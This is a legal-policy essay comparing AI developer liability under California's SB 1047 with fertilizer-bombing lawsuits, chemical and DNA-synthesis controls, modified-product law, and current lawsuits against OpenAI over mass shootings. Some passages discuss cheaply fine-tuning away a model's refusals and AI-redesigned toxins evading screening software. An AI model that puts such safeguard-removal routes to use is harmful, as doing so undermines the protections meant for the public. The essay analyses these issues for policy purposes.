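During the debate over SB 1047, From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* called for Congress to override state laws and separate the liability of users from that of researchers. It proposed "good samaritan" protections for developers of language models, modelled on internet rules. The term "good samaritan" comes from the part of Section 230 on removing objectionable material. Section 230 concerns other people's posts, so it is an awkward fit for a chatbot's answers, which the developer's own system composes. The proposal would also have gone beyond clarifying who is to blame, because a developer might have kept its immunity after ignoring a cheap precaution.

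Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower liability shield in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers that publish technical documentation when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes with their products. A doctor can check a model's advice and has duties to the patient, so a responsible person stands between the developer and the victim, which is not the case when a terrorist uses the model. Ball's proposed private certification scheme addresses misuse more directly. It would give developers immunity if they met outside standards, which SB 3444 did not require.

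Other industries have sought similar protection. Legal Theory Blog's *Mullenix on Industrywide Legislative Liability Immunity* (2026) describes an April 2026 bill in Congress, modeled on the 2005 gun law, that would shield energy companies from most climate lawsuits.

Several recent AI proposals would hold developers liable rather than shield them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced a day after SB 3444, would let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. If a business intentionally misused an AI product, contrary to the developer's express warranty, the business would be liable in the developer's place or alongside it, depending on how a court read the text. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft federal bill in March 2026 that would expose developers to both negligence and strict liability claims,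 according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that after the summer's incidents with AI agents, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers as well as users of advanced models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Gun makers obtained legal protection from lawsuits after years of being sued over shootings, whereas AI developers asking for similar protection now would need legislators to grant it before any court has decided what they owe the victims of a catastrophe.

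## Fertilizer and other dangerous chemicals

Chemicals were probably the least prominent comparison in the SB 1047 debate. No legislator, company or trade group appears to have based an argument on them. The clearest example comes from the online discussion of the bill's first draft, where a critic who also mentioned chainsaws and milling machines asked whether a simple fertilizer bomb would cause enough casualties to meet the bill's test. The critic suspected that a small, free chatbot could already help someone build one.

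That question concerned the size of the harm, not who should pay for it. The bomb that destroyed the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City in April 1995 killed 168 people, which any court would call mass casualties. The bomb under New York's World Trade Center in February 1993 killed six people and injured about a thousand, so whether it caused mass casualties would depend on whether the injured counted. Lawyers usually reserve "chemical weapon" for poisons, so both attacks would more likely have fallen under clause (D), the catch-all for comparable harms, than under clause (A).

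The critic also claimed that makers aren't usually liable once a user has modified their product. After both bombings, people sued the companies they believed had made the fertilizer, and the courts sided with the companies.

### The Oklahoma City bombing

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer and, in a different grade, an ingredient of commercial explosives. According to the victims' complaint, the bombers bought theirs under a false name from a farm co-operative in McPherson, Kansas. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), the victims asked a federal trial court in Oklahoma to hold the manufacturer liable for negligence and for selling a defective product. They offered alternative accounts of what it had done wrong:

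- it had sold explosive-grade material labelled as fertilizer, and true fertilizer would not have worked in the bomb;
- even if the material was true fertilizer, the company had left out additives, known to the industry, that would have prevented the explosion;
- it should not have sold ammonium nitrate as fertilizer at all, because the dangers outweighed the benefits.

The victims also alleged that ICI had long known of the danger. They said two of its representatives had helped run a trade association's symposium in the early 1970s, where a speaker asked to what extent malicious people could make big explosions with ordinary fertilizer.

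Chief Judge David Russell dismissed the case before trial. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so ICI won even if it had mislabelled its product. Russell applied Oklahoma's rule on superseding causes, under which a later act relieves the earlier party of liability if it was independent of that party's conduct, adequate by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. He held that the bombing met all three conditions. The fertilizer might have made the attack easier, but selling it had not led anyone to plan one.

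Under Oklahoma law, a crime can be "adequate" by itself to cause harm even if a product made the crime possible. The bombers' acts can therefore count as adequate even though the bombers needed the fertilizer, which seems odd. Almost any deliberate crime would pass this part of the test, so the outcome depends largely on whether the crime was foreseeable.

Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen that a terrorist might use ammonium nitrate, but held that this was not enough when the typical buyer was a farmer. He compared the case with *Henry v. Merck* (1989), in which an employee stole sulfuric acid from work and used it as a weapon. The employer was not liable, because the employee had given it no reason to expect this.

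The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in 1998. It also rejected the product claim because the fertilizer was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer, according to LexPlug's case brief, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc.*

### The World Trade Center bombing

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, sued three fertilizer companies. It argued mainly that they could have made the fertilizer safer at little cost. In 1968 Samuel Porter had patented a process for mixing ammonium nitrate with another fertilizer, which the Port Authority said stopped it from detonating. One stated purpose of making the patent available was to deter bombers, and from 1985 anyone could use the process without paying for a licence.

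The Port Authority also pointed to earlier government efforts to regulate fertilizer. Several American states had considered requiring such treatment after a bombing at the University of Wisconsin, but manufacturers opposed the bills and they failed. Britain and Ireland limited the nitrate content of fertilizer after terrorist attacks, and France required detonation tests.

None of this persuaded the Third Circuit, which held in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999) that the companies owed the Port Authority no duty. The fertilizer was not explosive as sold, the terrorists had altered it, and the companies had no control over it after the sale. New Jersey law can make a manufacturer liable for a misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. But the judges thought this bombing had been only a remote possibility, given one accident 50 years earlier, one attack in the United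 States almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad.

Under New York law, the claim would have failed even if the misuse had been foreseeable. The judges relied on *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), in which a customer died after someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop. The plaintiff argued that solid tablets would have been harder to poison. A criminal had poisoned Tylenol the same way four years before the customer's death, but the court still held that the company had no duty to design its product against tampering.

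The Port Authority also said that the companies should have told their distributors to confirm that buyers had a lawful purpose. The judges found no case that supported this duty. They added that the terrorists were so determined that a warning to distributors would not have stopped them. This reason is weaker, because a determined buyer may still fail if no one will sell to him. Because there was no trial, nobody heard evidence about how easily these terrorists could have found another supplier.

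The court also did not compare the cost of the additive with the harm it might prevent, as the Hand formula would require. Suppose, using invented figures, that the industry sells 2 million tonnes a year and the additive costs $2 a tonne, or $4 million in all. If the additive lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion bombing by 1 in 100, it prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year and is worth the price. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 1,000, it prevents $1 million and is not worth the price. The smaller effect may be closer to the truth, since a National Research Council committee reported in 1998 that it knew of no practical additive that would reliably stop the fertilizer from detonating.

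### Whether the rulings still hold

The fertilizer cases help AI developers on liability more than the car cases do. They involved terrorism on the scale that SB 1047 addressed, and the plaintiffs could name a precaution, yet the manufacturers won without a trial. A developer's lawyer could argue that a model's answer, like fertilizer, is harmless until a criminal adds his own materials and effort. Supporters of the bill who said that tort law already made developers guard against such attacks were therefore overconfident. California's courts would not have to follow either decision, but lawyers would certainly cite both.

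Judge William Hoeveler, who agreed with the result in the Port Authority's case, doubted that it would last. He wrote that both precedents rested largely on the crime being unforeseeable, which he called "a slender and temporal reed". He thought that experience and the failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties. After two such bombings in just over two years, a manufacturer could hardly call a third a remote possibility.

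Hoeveler's point is convincing for the Oklahoma ruling and the New Jersey part of the other case. It is less convincing for New York, where the court found no duty however foreseeable the crime. Similarly, an AI developer whose own tests show that a model can help with a nerve agent can't easily say later that it never imagined such a use, though it could still argue that it owed no duty.

The Third Circuit also wrote that it would leave any expansion of manufacturers' duties to the legislature. With SB 1047, a legislature tried to create such a duty. The fertilizer rulings therefore count against holding developers liable under existing law, but not against the bill.

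### Security at chemical plants

Legislators have mostly dealt with dangerous chemicals by controlling who can get them. The main American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), began in 2007. According to C&EN's *Congress Extends Security Program For Chemical Facilities*, any facility that held more than a set quantity of any of over 300 hazardous chemicals had to assess its risks and send a security plan to the Department of Homeland Security. The department reviewed the plan and required protections that matched the risk. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,300 high-risk facilities, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*.

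The programme then lapsed. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, says in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* that since 28 July 2023 it has been unable to inspect facilities, make them report their chemicals or require them to follow their security plans.

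Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks* reports that, four months into the lapse, CISA estimated that 200 new facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that it had missed the chance to check 36,000 workers against a terrorist database. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that the programme still had not returned three years after it ended.

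Even when it was in force, CFATS depended on companies to report their own chemicals. In April 2013 a fire set off ammonium nitrate at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, and the explosion killed 15 people. The company had never reported its stock to the department. SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, because it relied on each developer to recognise that its model was covered and to report its own incidents.

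CFATS also regulated facilities rather than sales. Congress passed a separate law in 2007 requiring the department to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not finished them when California's legislature voted on SB 1047 in 2024.

### Checks on buyers

The European Union regulates the sale of chemicals that people can use to make explosives at home. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying the most dangerous of these chemicals above set concentrations, although member states may license private buyers for some. Businesses and farmers can still buy them, but the seller must check the customer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep a record of this for 18 months.

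Sellers and online marketplaces must also report a suspicious transaction to the national authorities within 24 hours, even if they refused the sale. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for, orders an unusual amount or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Sellers must report a significant theft or disappearance within 24 hours of discovering it.

American law has a similar rule for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. A regulated seller must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration about orders of extraordinary size, uncommon methods of payment or delivery, and anything else that suggests a criminal use. Distributors of controlled medicines must run a system for detecting suspicious orders and report them.

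A seller can even be criminally liable for filling an order. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order company that had kept selling morphine to a small-town doctor in amounts far beyond what a lawful practice could use. Three years earlier, the court had refused to treat suppliers of sugar and yeast as conspirators with bootleggers merely because they knew about the illegal stills. Many people buy sugar for innocent purposes, and its sale was unrestricted, whereas morphine was a restricted drug and the size of the orders showed that the doctor was using it illegally.

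### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to an AI developer's. A scientist sends a genetic sequence as a computer file, and the company sends back the DNA. The danger depends on the sequence, so the company can check each order against the sequences of known pathogens and toxins before making anything. It can also ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Many large providers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

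In April 2024, while SB 1047 was in the Senate, the White House published a framework that required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screened sequences and customers, kept records and reported suspicious orders. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline and had not published a replacement by the end of the year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 nevertheless called for a screening requirement with real enforcement, again for institutions that receive federal research money.

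At the end of 2025, no federal statute required every American gene synthesis provider to screen its orders, and a privately funded customer could lawfully use a provider that did not. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, would have required such screening but had not passed.

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that some screening software did not recognise them. The team worked with the software's makers to update it, and the new versions caught most, but not all, of the redesigned proteins. Developers of AI models that could be used to evade controls on materials may therefore need to help keep those controls effective.

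### SB 1047 beside the chemical rules

SB 1047's duties were more like these controls than like the tort rules for fertilizer makers, because most of the duties applied before anyone was hurt. The table compares the main duties and controls.

| Duty | Rules on chemicals | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger | CFATS facilities assessed their own risks until 2023 | Developers test models before release |
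| Keep the product secure | CFATS required a security plan with government approval | Developers write a security protocol, with no approval needed |
| Check customers | EU sellers check identity, trade and intended use | Only operators of large computing clusters check customers |
| Report problems | EU sellers report suspicious orders and thefts within 24 hours | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours |
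| Pay for harm | Manufacturers won both fertilizer cases | Developers may pay damages and penalties after a violation |

CFATS was stricter than SB 1047 about approval, which led to a backlog. By 2014 so many security plans were awaiting review that Congress created a faster procedure for lower-risk facilities, C&EN reports. SB 1047 avoided this kind of backlog by letting each developer judge its own protocol first, but that made it less certain that the protocol was good enough. France's detonation test, like the crash tests for cars, gave manufacturers a clearer task than the bill gave developers, who only had to record their own tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

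The bill was more lenient about customers than the European rules. Its list of reportable incidents included theft of a model's parameters and unauthorized use of a model to cause a critical harm. It did not include asking about a nerve agent and then giving up, so a user's alarming questions would not clearly have counted.

The closest equivalent to a chemical sale in SB 1047 was the sale of computing power. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and ask whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. A first violation would have carried a penalty of up to $50,000.

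Computing power suits this treatment because a seller can measure it. The bill's definition covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations at that speed takes

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about 11.6 days of continuous work at the cluster's theoretical maximum. Nobody does that by accident, and a customer who orders that much is as conspicuous as one who orders a lorryload of fertilizer. The finished model is another matter, since a dangerous question takes no more computing than a harmless one.

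### Where chemicals differ from models

A stock check will show that a tonne of fertilizer has been stolen from a warehouse, but a developer whose model's parameters are copied still has the original and may notice nothing. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a theft, starting only when they learned of it or had good reason to believe it had happened, so the reporting duty would have been of little use without the duty to protect the model.

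A chemical is also used up in an attack, so a second attack requires another purchase, which gives the authorities another chance to notice. But one user can post a model's answer online for thousands of people, so giving a dangerous answer by mistake is harder to correct than selling a chemical to the wrong person.

A chemical seller can learn more from checking a buyer than an AI developer can from checking a user. Someone without a farm has little reason to order several tonnes of fertilizer, but people who are not chemists may ask about poisons because they are writing a novel or worry about their well. A buyer can also go to several shops, just as a user can split a plan into innocent-looking requests. The European rule reduces that problem for chemicals by sending reports to one national contact point, but SB 1047 had no equivalent system for developers to share warnings about users.

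Opponents could have drawn a good argument from this. If a chemical attack needs a controlled chemical, the government can control the chemical and leave the information alone, as it mostly does with books. The argument works only where an attacker needs a scarce material. A cyberattack on a power grid needs neither fertilizer nor DNA, so restricting sales of materials could not prevent the crimes covered by limb (B). The argument also assumes that the government actually runs the controls, and American controls have been patchy.

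### A plot with a published method

Suppose a gang plans a chemical weapon attack that will kill hundreds of people. It needs a legally controlled chemical and a method, which is in a library book that anyone can read and follow. One member asks a covered model about the method, and the model restates what is in the book. The gang then poses as a small business, buys the chemical and carries out the attack.

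The gang members are guilty of murder whatever anyone else did. Under tort law, the chemical's manufacturer could rely on the fertilizer cases and would probably owe the victims nothing. The shop that sold it might be liable if it had ignored obvious signs of what the buyer intended, much like the store that sold a rifle to a drunken man. The book's author would not be liable unless he had meant to help criminals, and the developer would have at least as good a defence as the manufacturer.

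If the chemical was on the European list and was sold in the EU, most of the responsibility before the attack would lie with the seller. The seller would have to ask for proof of identity and a plausible use, and report the order if the answers were odd. A seller who did this and was still deceived would have complied with the rules. In the United States, the seller's duties would depend on the chemical. Federal reporting rules would apply to the sale of a drug precursor, but a fertilizer sale might require no federal check on the buyer. A high-risk factory that stored the chemical would have needed a CFATS plan before July 2023, but not since.

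SB 1047 would not have made the developer liable for the attack. The deaths are on the scale that limb (A) covers, but they don't count as critical harm under the public-information exclusion, because an ordinary person could have got the method from the book. A developer that had skipped its tests would still have broken the bill's rules, and the Attorney General might have asked a court to order it to run them.

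The result could change if the model, acting as an agent, invented the fake business and ordered the chemical itself, because the exclusion covered only information.

The result could also change if only a trained chemist could follow the book and the model explained it to people who could not. Suppose that 10 percent of such gangs could work out the method alone and 50 percent could with the model, and that the chance of getting the chemical is independent of this. If *a* is that chance, the model raises the gang's chance of success from

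0.1 × a to 0.5 × a

With good checks on buyers, *a* might be 10 percent, and the model adds 4 percentage points to the danger. If nobody checks buyers, *a* is 100 percent and the model adds 40 points. A safeguard on the model therefore prevents ten times as much danger where the chemical is uncontrolled. The case for regulating chemicals rather than models is strong in a country that regulates chemicals, and weaker in one that has let its main programme lapse.

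## Modified models and the control a developer keeps

A car maker loses control of a car after selling it, and the buyer may then alter it. Just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, From the New World, a newsletter whose author belongs to the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, objected that the bill would have punished developers for how other people modified their models, as well as for how they used them. It compared this to punishing a car manufacturer because someone mounted a machine gun on its car and went around shooting people. The newsletter added that someone modifying a model can, at almost no cost, put in sensitive or even classified data that the original never contained.

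The comparison suits that kind of modification. The danger comes from the gun, and no manufacturer can build a car that a gun can't be bolted to. If someone trains a published model on stolen weapons documents, most of the danger likewise comes from the documents. But the bill's supporters worried at least as much about modifications that remove safeguards. A developer may train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents without removing the information from the model, and someone else can then train it to stop refusing. That is more like a car that leaves the factory with the machine gun already fitted under an easily removed cover.

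SB 1047 used one term, "post-training modification", for both. The term covered fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. The exclusion for combined software would have protected a developer whose model contributed nothing material to an attack program, but it did not mention added data. If someone had trained a model on classified documents, its developer would have had to argue that releasing the model had not materially enabled the resulting harm, or that no reasonable precaution could have dealt with documents the developer had never seen. The second argument would probably have succeeded.

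The machine-gun comparison would have been fairer if applied to the early draft, which treated a model as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that fine-tuning could introduce almost anything, so a developer could hardly ever show that its model was safe.

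### Who was responsible for an altered copy

Under the final text of SB 1047, a person who fine-tuned a covered model took on all of a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning passed both a computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost threshold of $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer alone had duties under the bill. The original developer's written protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modification.

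Suppose someone downloads a covered model, spends $50,000 training out its refusals and uses it to black out a region. That person is a criminal but not a developer under the bill. The original developer would have been liable if it had ignored the possibility of such a cheap change. It would have had a good defence if it had tested a copy without the refusals and reasonably found little danger in it. It could also have argued that the bill's flawed list of derivatives, read literally, omitted copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The state could have answered that the published model itself had materially enabled the attack, and that the duty to assess modifications applied however little they cost.

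Now suppose a company spends $15 million on fine-tuning. Rodriguez told her listeners that the fine-tuner bears responsibility from $10 million upwards, but this leaves out the computing condition. If *p* is the price of one operation, $15 million buys

$15 million ÷ *p*

operations. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which the bill's two thresholds for new models coincide, that is 1.5 × 10^25, or half of what the bill required. Jack Clark's estimates of $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 operations imply between about 1.4 and 2.1 × 10^25. At 2024 prices, then, the company would probably not have become a developer, and the original developer would have stayed responsible for the altered copy. The price had to fall to 50 cents per 10^18 operations before $15 million was enough.

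Once the company met both conditions, it would have had to test its version, write a protocol and hire an auditor. The original developer would have been mostly free of responsibility for that version, but its own protocol would still have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought the $10 million threshold was too high. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, he says that very few fine-tuning projects cost that much, so the rule might be unfair to Meta and too easy on companies that build applications. He wanted those companies to share responsibility, especially if they sold agents that act in the real world. There is a reasonable case for the high threshold, because the original developer usually knows the model best and can best afford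 to test it. But a company that spends $5 million turning a covered model into an agent knows its own customers much better than Meta does, and the bill gave it no duties. People harmed by the agent could have relied only on existing tort law to hold that company responsible.

The bill also required developers to take reasonable cybersecurity measures against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning expert attackers with large resources. A developer that left its model's parameters on a poorly protected server would have violated the bill. A developer with strong defences might not have, even if a foreign intelligence service broke through them, since reasonable protections sometimes fail.

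A developer can also lose control of a model through theft. A company that offers its model only through a website can filter questions and answers on its own servers, but a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without those filters and fine-tune it as freely as if the company had published it. Securing a hosted model against theft therefore also helps prevent others from modifying it.

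The shutdown duty did not cover stolen or published copies of a model. A developer had to be able to stop training its model and stop running any copies "controlled by" the developer, and copies on other people's computers were outside its control. Calvin told Rodriguez that Fei-Fei Li was wrong to claim in her letter against the bill that the shutdown requirement applied to open-source models. He was right about the final text, but the exemption helped developers less than it might seem, because a developer that could not recall its model after release had more reason to be careful before releasing it.

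### Guardrails that come off

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng based his case partly on the technical claim that nobody could stop people from fine-tuning away an open model's safety training. He returned to the point in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, where he quoted a requirement to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" and observed that even leading researchers disagreed about how to do it. He also imagined a developer releasing a model with safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable, and a jury deciding years later, after opinions about AI had changed, that the safeguards were unreasonable.

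His quotation has an ellipsis where the final text has the words "controlled by the developer". With those words, the clause was mainly a rule about security and did not require a developer to prevent strangers from altering copies on their own machines. But open-weight developers also had broader duties to assess such alterations and to withhold a dangerous model, so his technical claim still mattered.

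Calvin used the same fact to reach the opposite conclusion. He asked Rodriguez to imagine "Llama 7", a future open-weight model from Meta. In his example, Meta's tests show that the model can very easily exploit unknown flaws in critical infrastructure software. Meta adds a guardrail to make the model refuse such requests, then releases the model. Someone removes the guardrail for a very small sum and causes a catastrophe. Calvin did not accept that Meta could then disclaim all responsibility, because it could easily have foreseen the removal. He acknowledged that guardrails on closed models are unreliable too, and that people would have to work out over time how much testing and protection was enough.

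If Ng was right about guardrails, Meta could not have treated this one as much of a precaution. One person who removes it can post the altered copy for everyone else. Suppose that a thousand people are able to remove the guardrail and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of posting the result. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^1000

or more than 99 percent. A careful developer would therefore have had to judge the model as if the guardrail were not there. If the model was fairly harmless without it, Meta could publish. If not, it needed a precaution that would last, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, delaying publication while engineers repaired the infrastructure, or offering the model only from its own servers.

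Labenz said in 2024 that researchers were working on safeguards that users could not easily undo, but that the work was at an early stage. Research in 2025 and 2026 has made some safeguards harder to remove, mainly by keeping dangerous material out of training. It has not produced one that reliably withstands someone determined to remove it, so Ng's premise still largely holds.

Ng could fairly conclude that SB 1047 would have stopped companies from publishing some models. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on the model. Suppose publishing Llama 7, instead of hosting it, is worth an additional $1 billion to the public but raises the chance of a $20 billion attack by 2 percentage points. The expected cost of the added danger is $400 million, so publication is reasonable. If the chance rises by 9 points, the expected cost is $1.8 billion and Meta should host the model. These figures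 are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. Ng's argument would exempt Meta in both cases. Calvin's example is convincing mainly because he assumed Meta's own tests had found a severe danger.

### Altered machines in product law

American product law is divided on liability for modified products, though *From the New World* described such liability as a radical departure. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, strict liability applies only if a product reaches its user without "substantial change", but courts disagree about whether the maker is still liable when it could have foreseen the change.

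New York's rule is more favourable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine crushed a young worker's hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that had been safe before the alteration, even if the alteration was foreseeable.

The same court later qualified the rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let an injured worker sue over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had designed it for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had taken off the guard. The court held that a manufacturer might have to warn users about a foreseeable alteration even if it was not liable for the design.

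California puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. Under its standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that blames a modification for the harm must prove that the change was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause.

After the Llama 7 catastrophe, Meta would therefore have a better defence in New York than in California. But victims in New York could point out that companies publish open-weight models partly so that others can modify them, which resembles the removable guard on the forklift. In either state, Meta could also argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause or that it owed the victims no duty. The employers in these cases altered machines to speed up work and did not mean to hurt anyone, whereas someone who strips the guardrail from Llama 7 to attack a power grid commits a serious crime.

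The manufacturer of the car with the machine gun would face little risk of liability in any jurisdiction. Even where manufacturers cannot use a foreseeable alteration as a defence, the victims would have to identify a defect in the car, and the car has none.

### Lending a model

Much of this changes if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The table compares what three makers can do once customers have their products.

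| After release | Car | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how a customer uses it | Rarely | No | Usually |
| Refuse a particular use | Hardly ever | No | Yes, if the provider recognises it |
| Repair a fault | By recall, if the owner cooperates | Only in copies that users choose to replace | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Take it away from a dangerous user | No | No | Yes, but the user may open another account |

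OpenAI says it uses these powers. According to Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, the company has said that when its system flags an account, a human reviewer considers whether to notify the authorities. The Straits Times' *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* reports that the company also says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", and that it tells the police about an imminent and credible risk to others.

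The provider of a hosted model is more like someone who lends a car than someone who sells one, because it supplies each answer separately and can stop at any time. A man who sells his car to a friend can do very little if he hears a month later that the friend has been driving drunk, but if he lends the car every weekend, he can refuse to lend it again.

Wrongly lending the car is negligent entrustment, the rule that let a Florida woman sue K-Mart for selling a rifle to a drunken man. The supplier must have had reason to think that particular person was dangerous, so general statistics about drunk drivers would not be enough. The loan itself is the careless act, so it is still careless even if the borrower could have got a car elsewhere, although that might affect whether the loan caused the injury.

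Lawyers have begun to apply the rule to chatbots. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in a California state court, lists negligent entrustment first, followed by claims including ordinary negligence and product liability. Courts developed the rule for physical things such as cars and guns, so a judge might refuse to extend it to a chatbot's answers.

It is also hard in practice to tell which users are dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack, and an automated detector catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users. It would flag 45 planners and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those flagged would be planning an attack. The problem is smaller once human reviewers have read the flagged conversations and picked out a few as credible threats.

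Liability that depends on knowledge can discourage a provider from reviewing conversations, because what it learns may later be used against it in court, while a provider that never looks can say it didn't know. The rule partly addresses this problem by also counting what a supplier had reason to know. SB 1047 instead made the quality of a developer's investigation part of reasonable care. Under either approach, an open-weight developer cannot learn what its users are asking, so it has to take its precautions before release.

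### Lawsuits over users' violence

American courts now have cases that depend on what a provider knew. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company has admitted banning the account over worrying use, and that she evaded the ban by opening a second account.

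According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended informing the police, and that company leaders overruled it. They say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised to the town for not reporting the account, but his apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to report it.

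In the first seven suits, filed in San Francisco in April, the families accused OpenAI of negligence for failing to alert the authorities, and of supplying a defective product that neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to help (Michigan Public, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including ones from the province and the school district.

OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, saying that the witnesses, the records and the relevant public policy were there. On 18 November it also asked for dismissal on other grounds, described in Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that it had no duty to alert the police. It adds that use of the account had dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three by November 2025, and that none of more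 than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "dynamic online service" rather than a tangible, static product. If the judge agrees, the product liability claims may fail, but the description raises the question of what the provider of a continuing service owes to people whom a client may hurt. The California Supreme Court considered that question for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A later statute generally limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

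One Tumbler Ridge plaintiff, whose wife died, has invoked the therapist's duty. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that courts should not hold it to that standard. OpenAI is plainly not a licensed therapist, and it has far more users than any therapist has patients. The plaintiffs have a better argument if they can prove that reviewers had already singled out this user. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has scheduled a hearing for 17 December 2026 on moving the cases to Canada and on a newspaper publisher's request to unseal records.

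The Florida State University suits depend less on what OpenAI's staff knew. Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty, is accused of killing two people at the university in April 2025. The family of one of them, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026 on claims including gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The family alleges that ChatGPT advised Ikner on operating weapons and on when the campus would be busiest, and never flagged the conversations. The family claims the chatbot "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

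OpenAI answers that ChatGPT gave facts that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage violence. SB 1047 had an exclusion for public information, but tort law has no equivalent rule that ends a case automatically. Under ordinary negligence principles, the availability of the facts elsewhere is relevant to whether the chatbot's answers made any difference. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in another of the suits, the company argued that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the federal court in late November to dismiss several amended suits. Both groups of cases were thus still at the motion-to-dismiss stage, and no jury had weighed the allegations.

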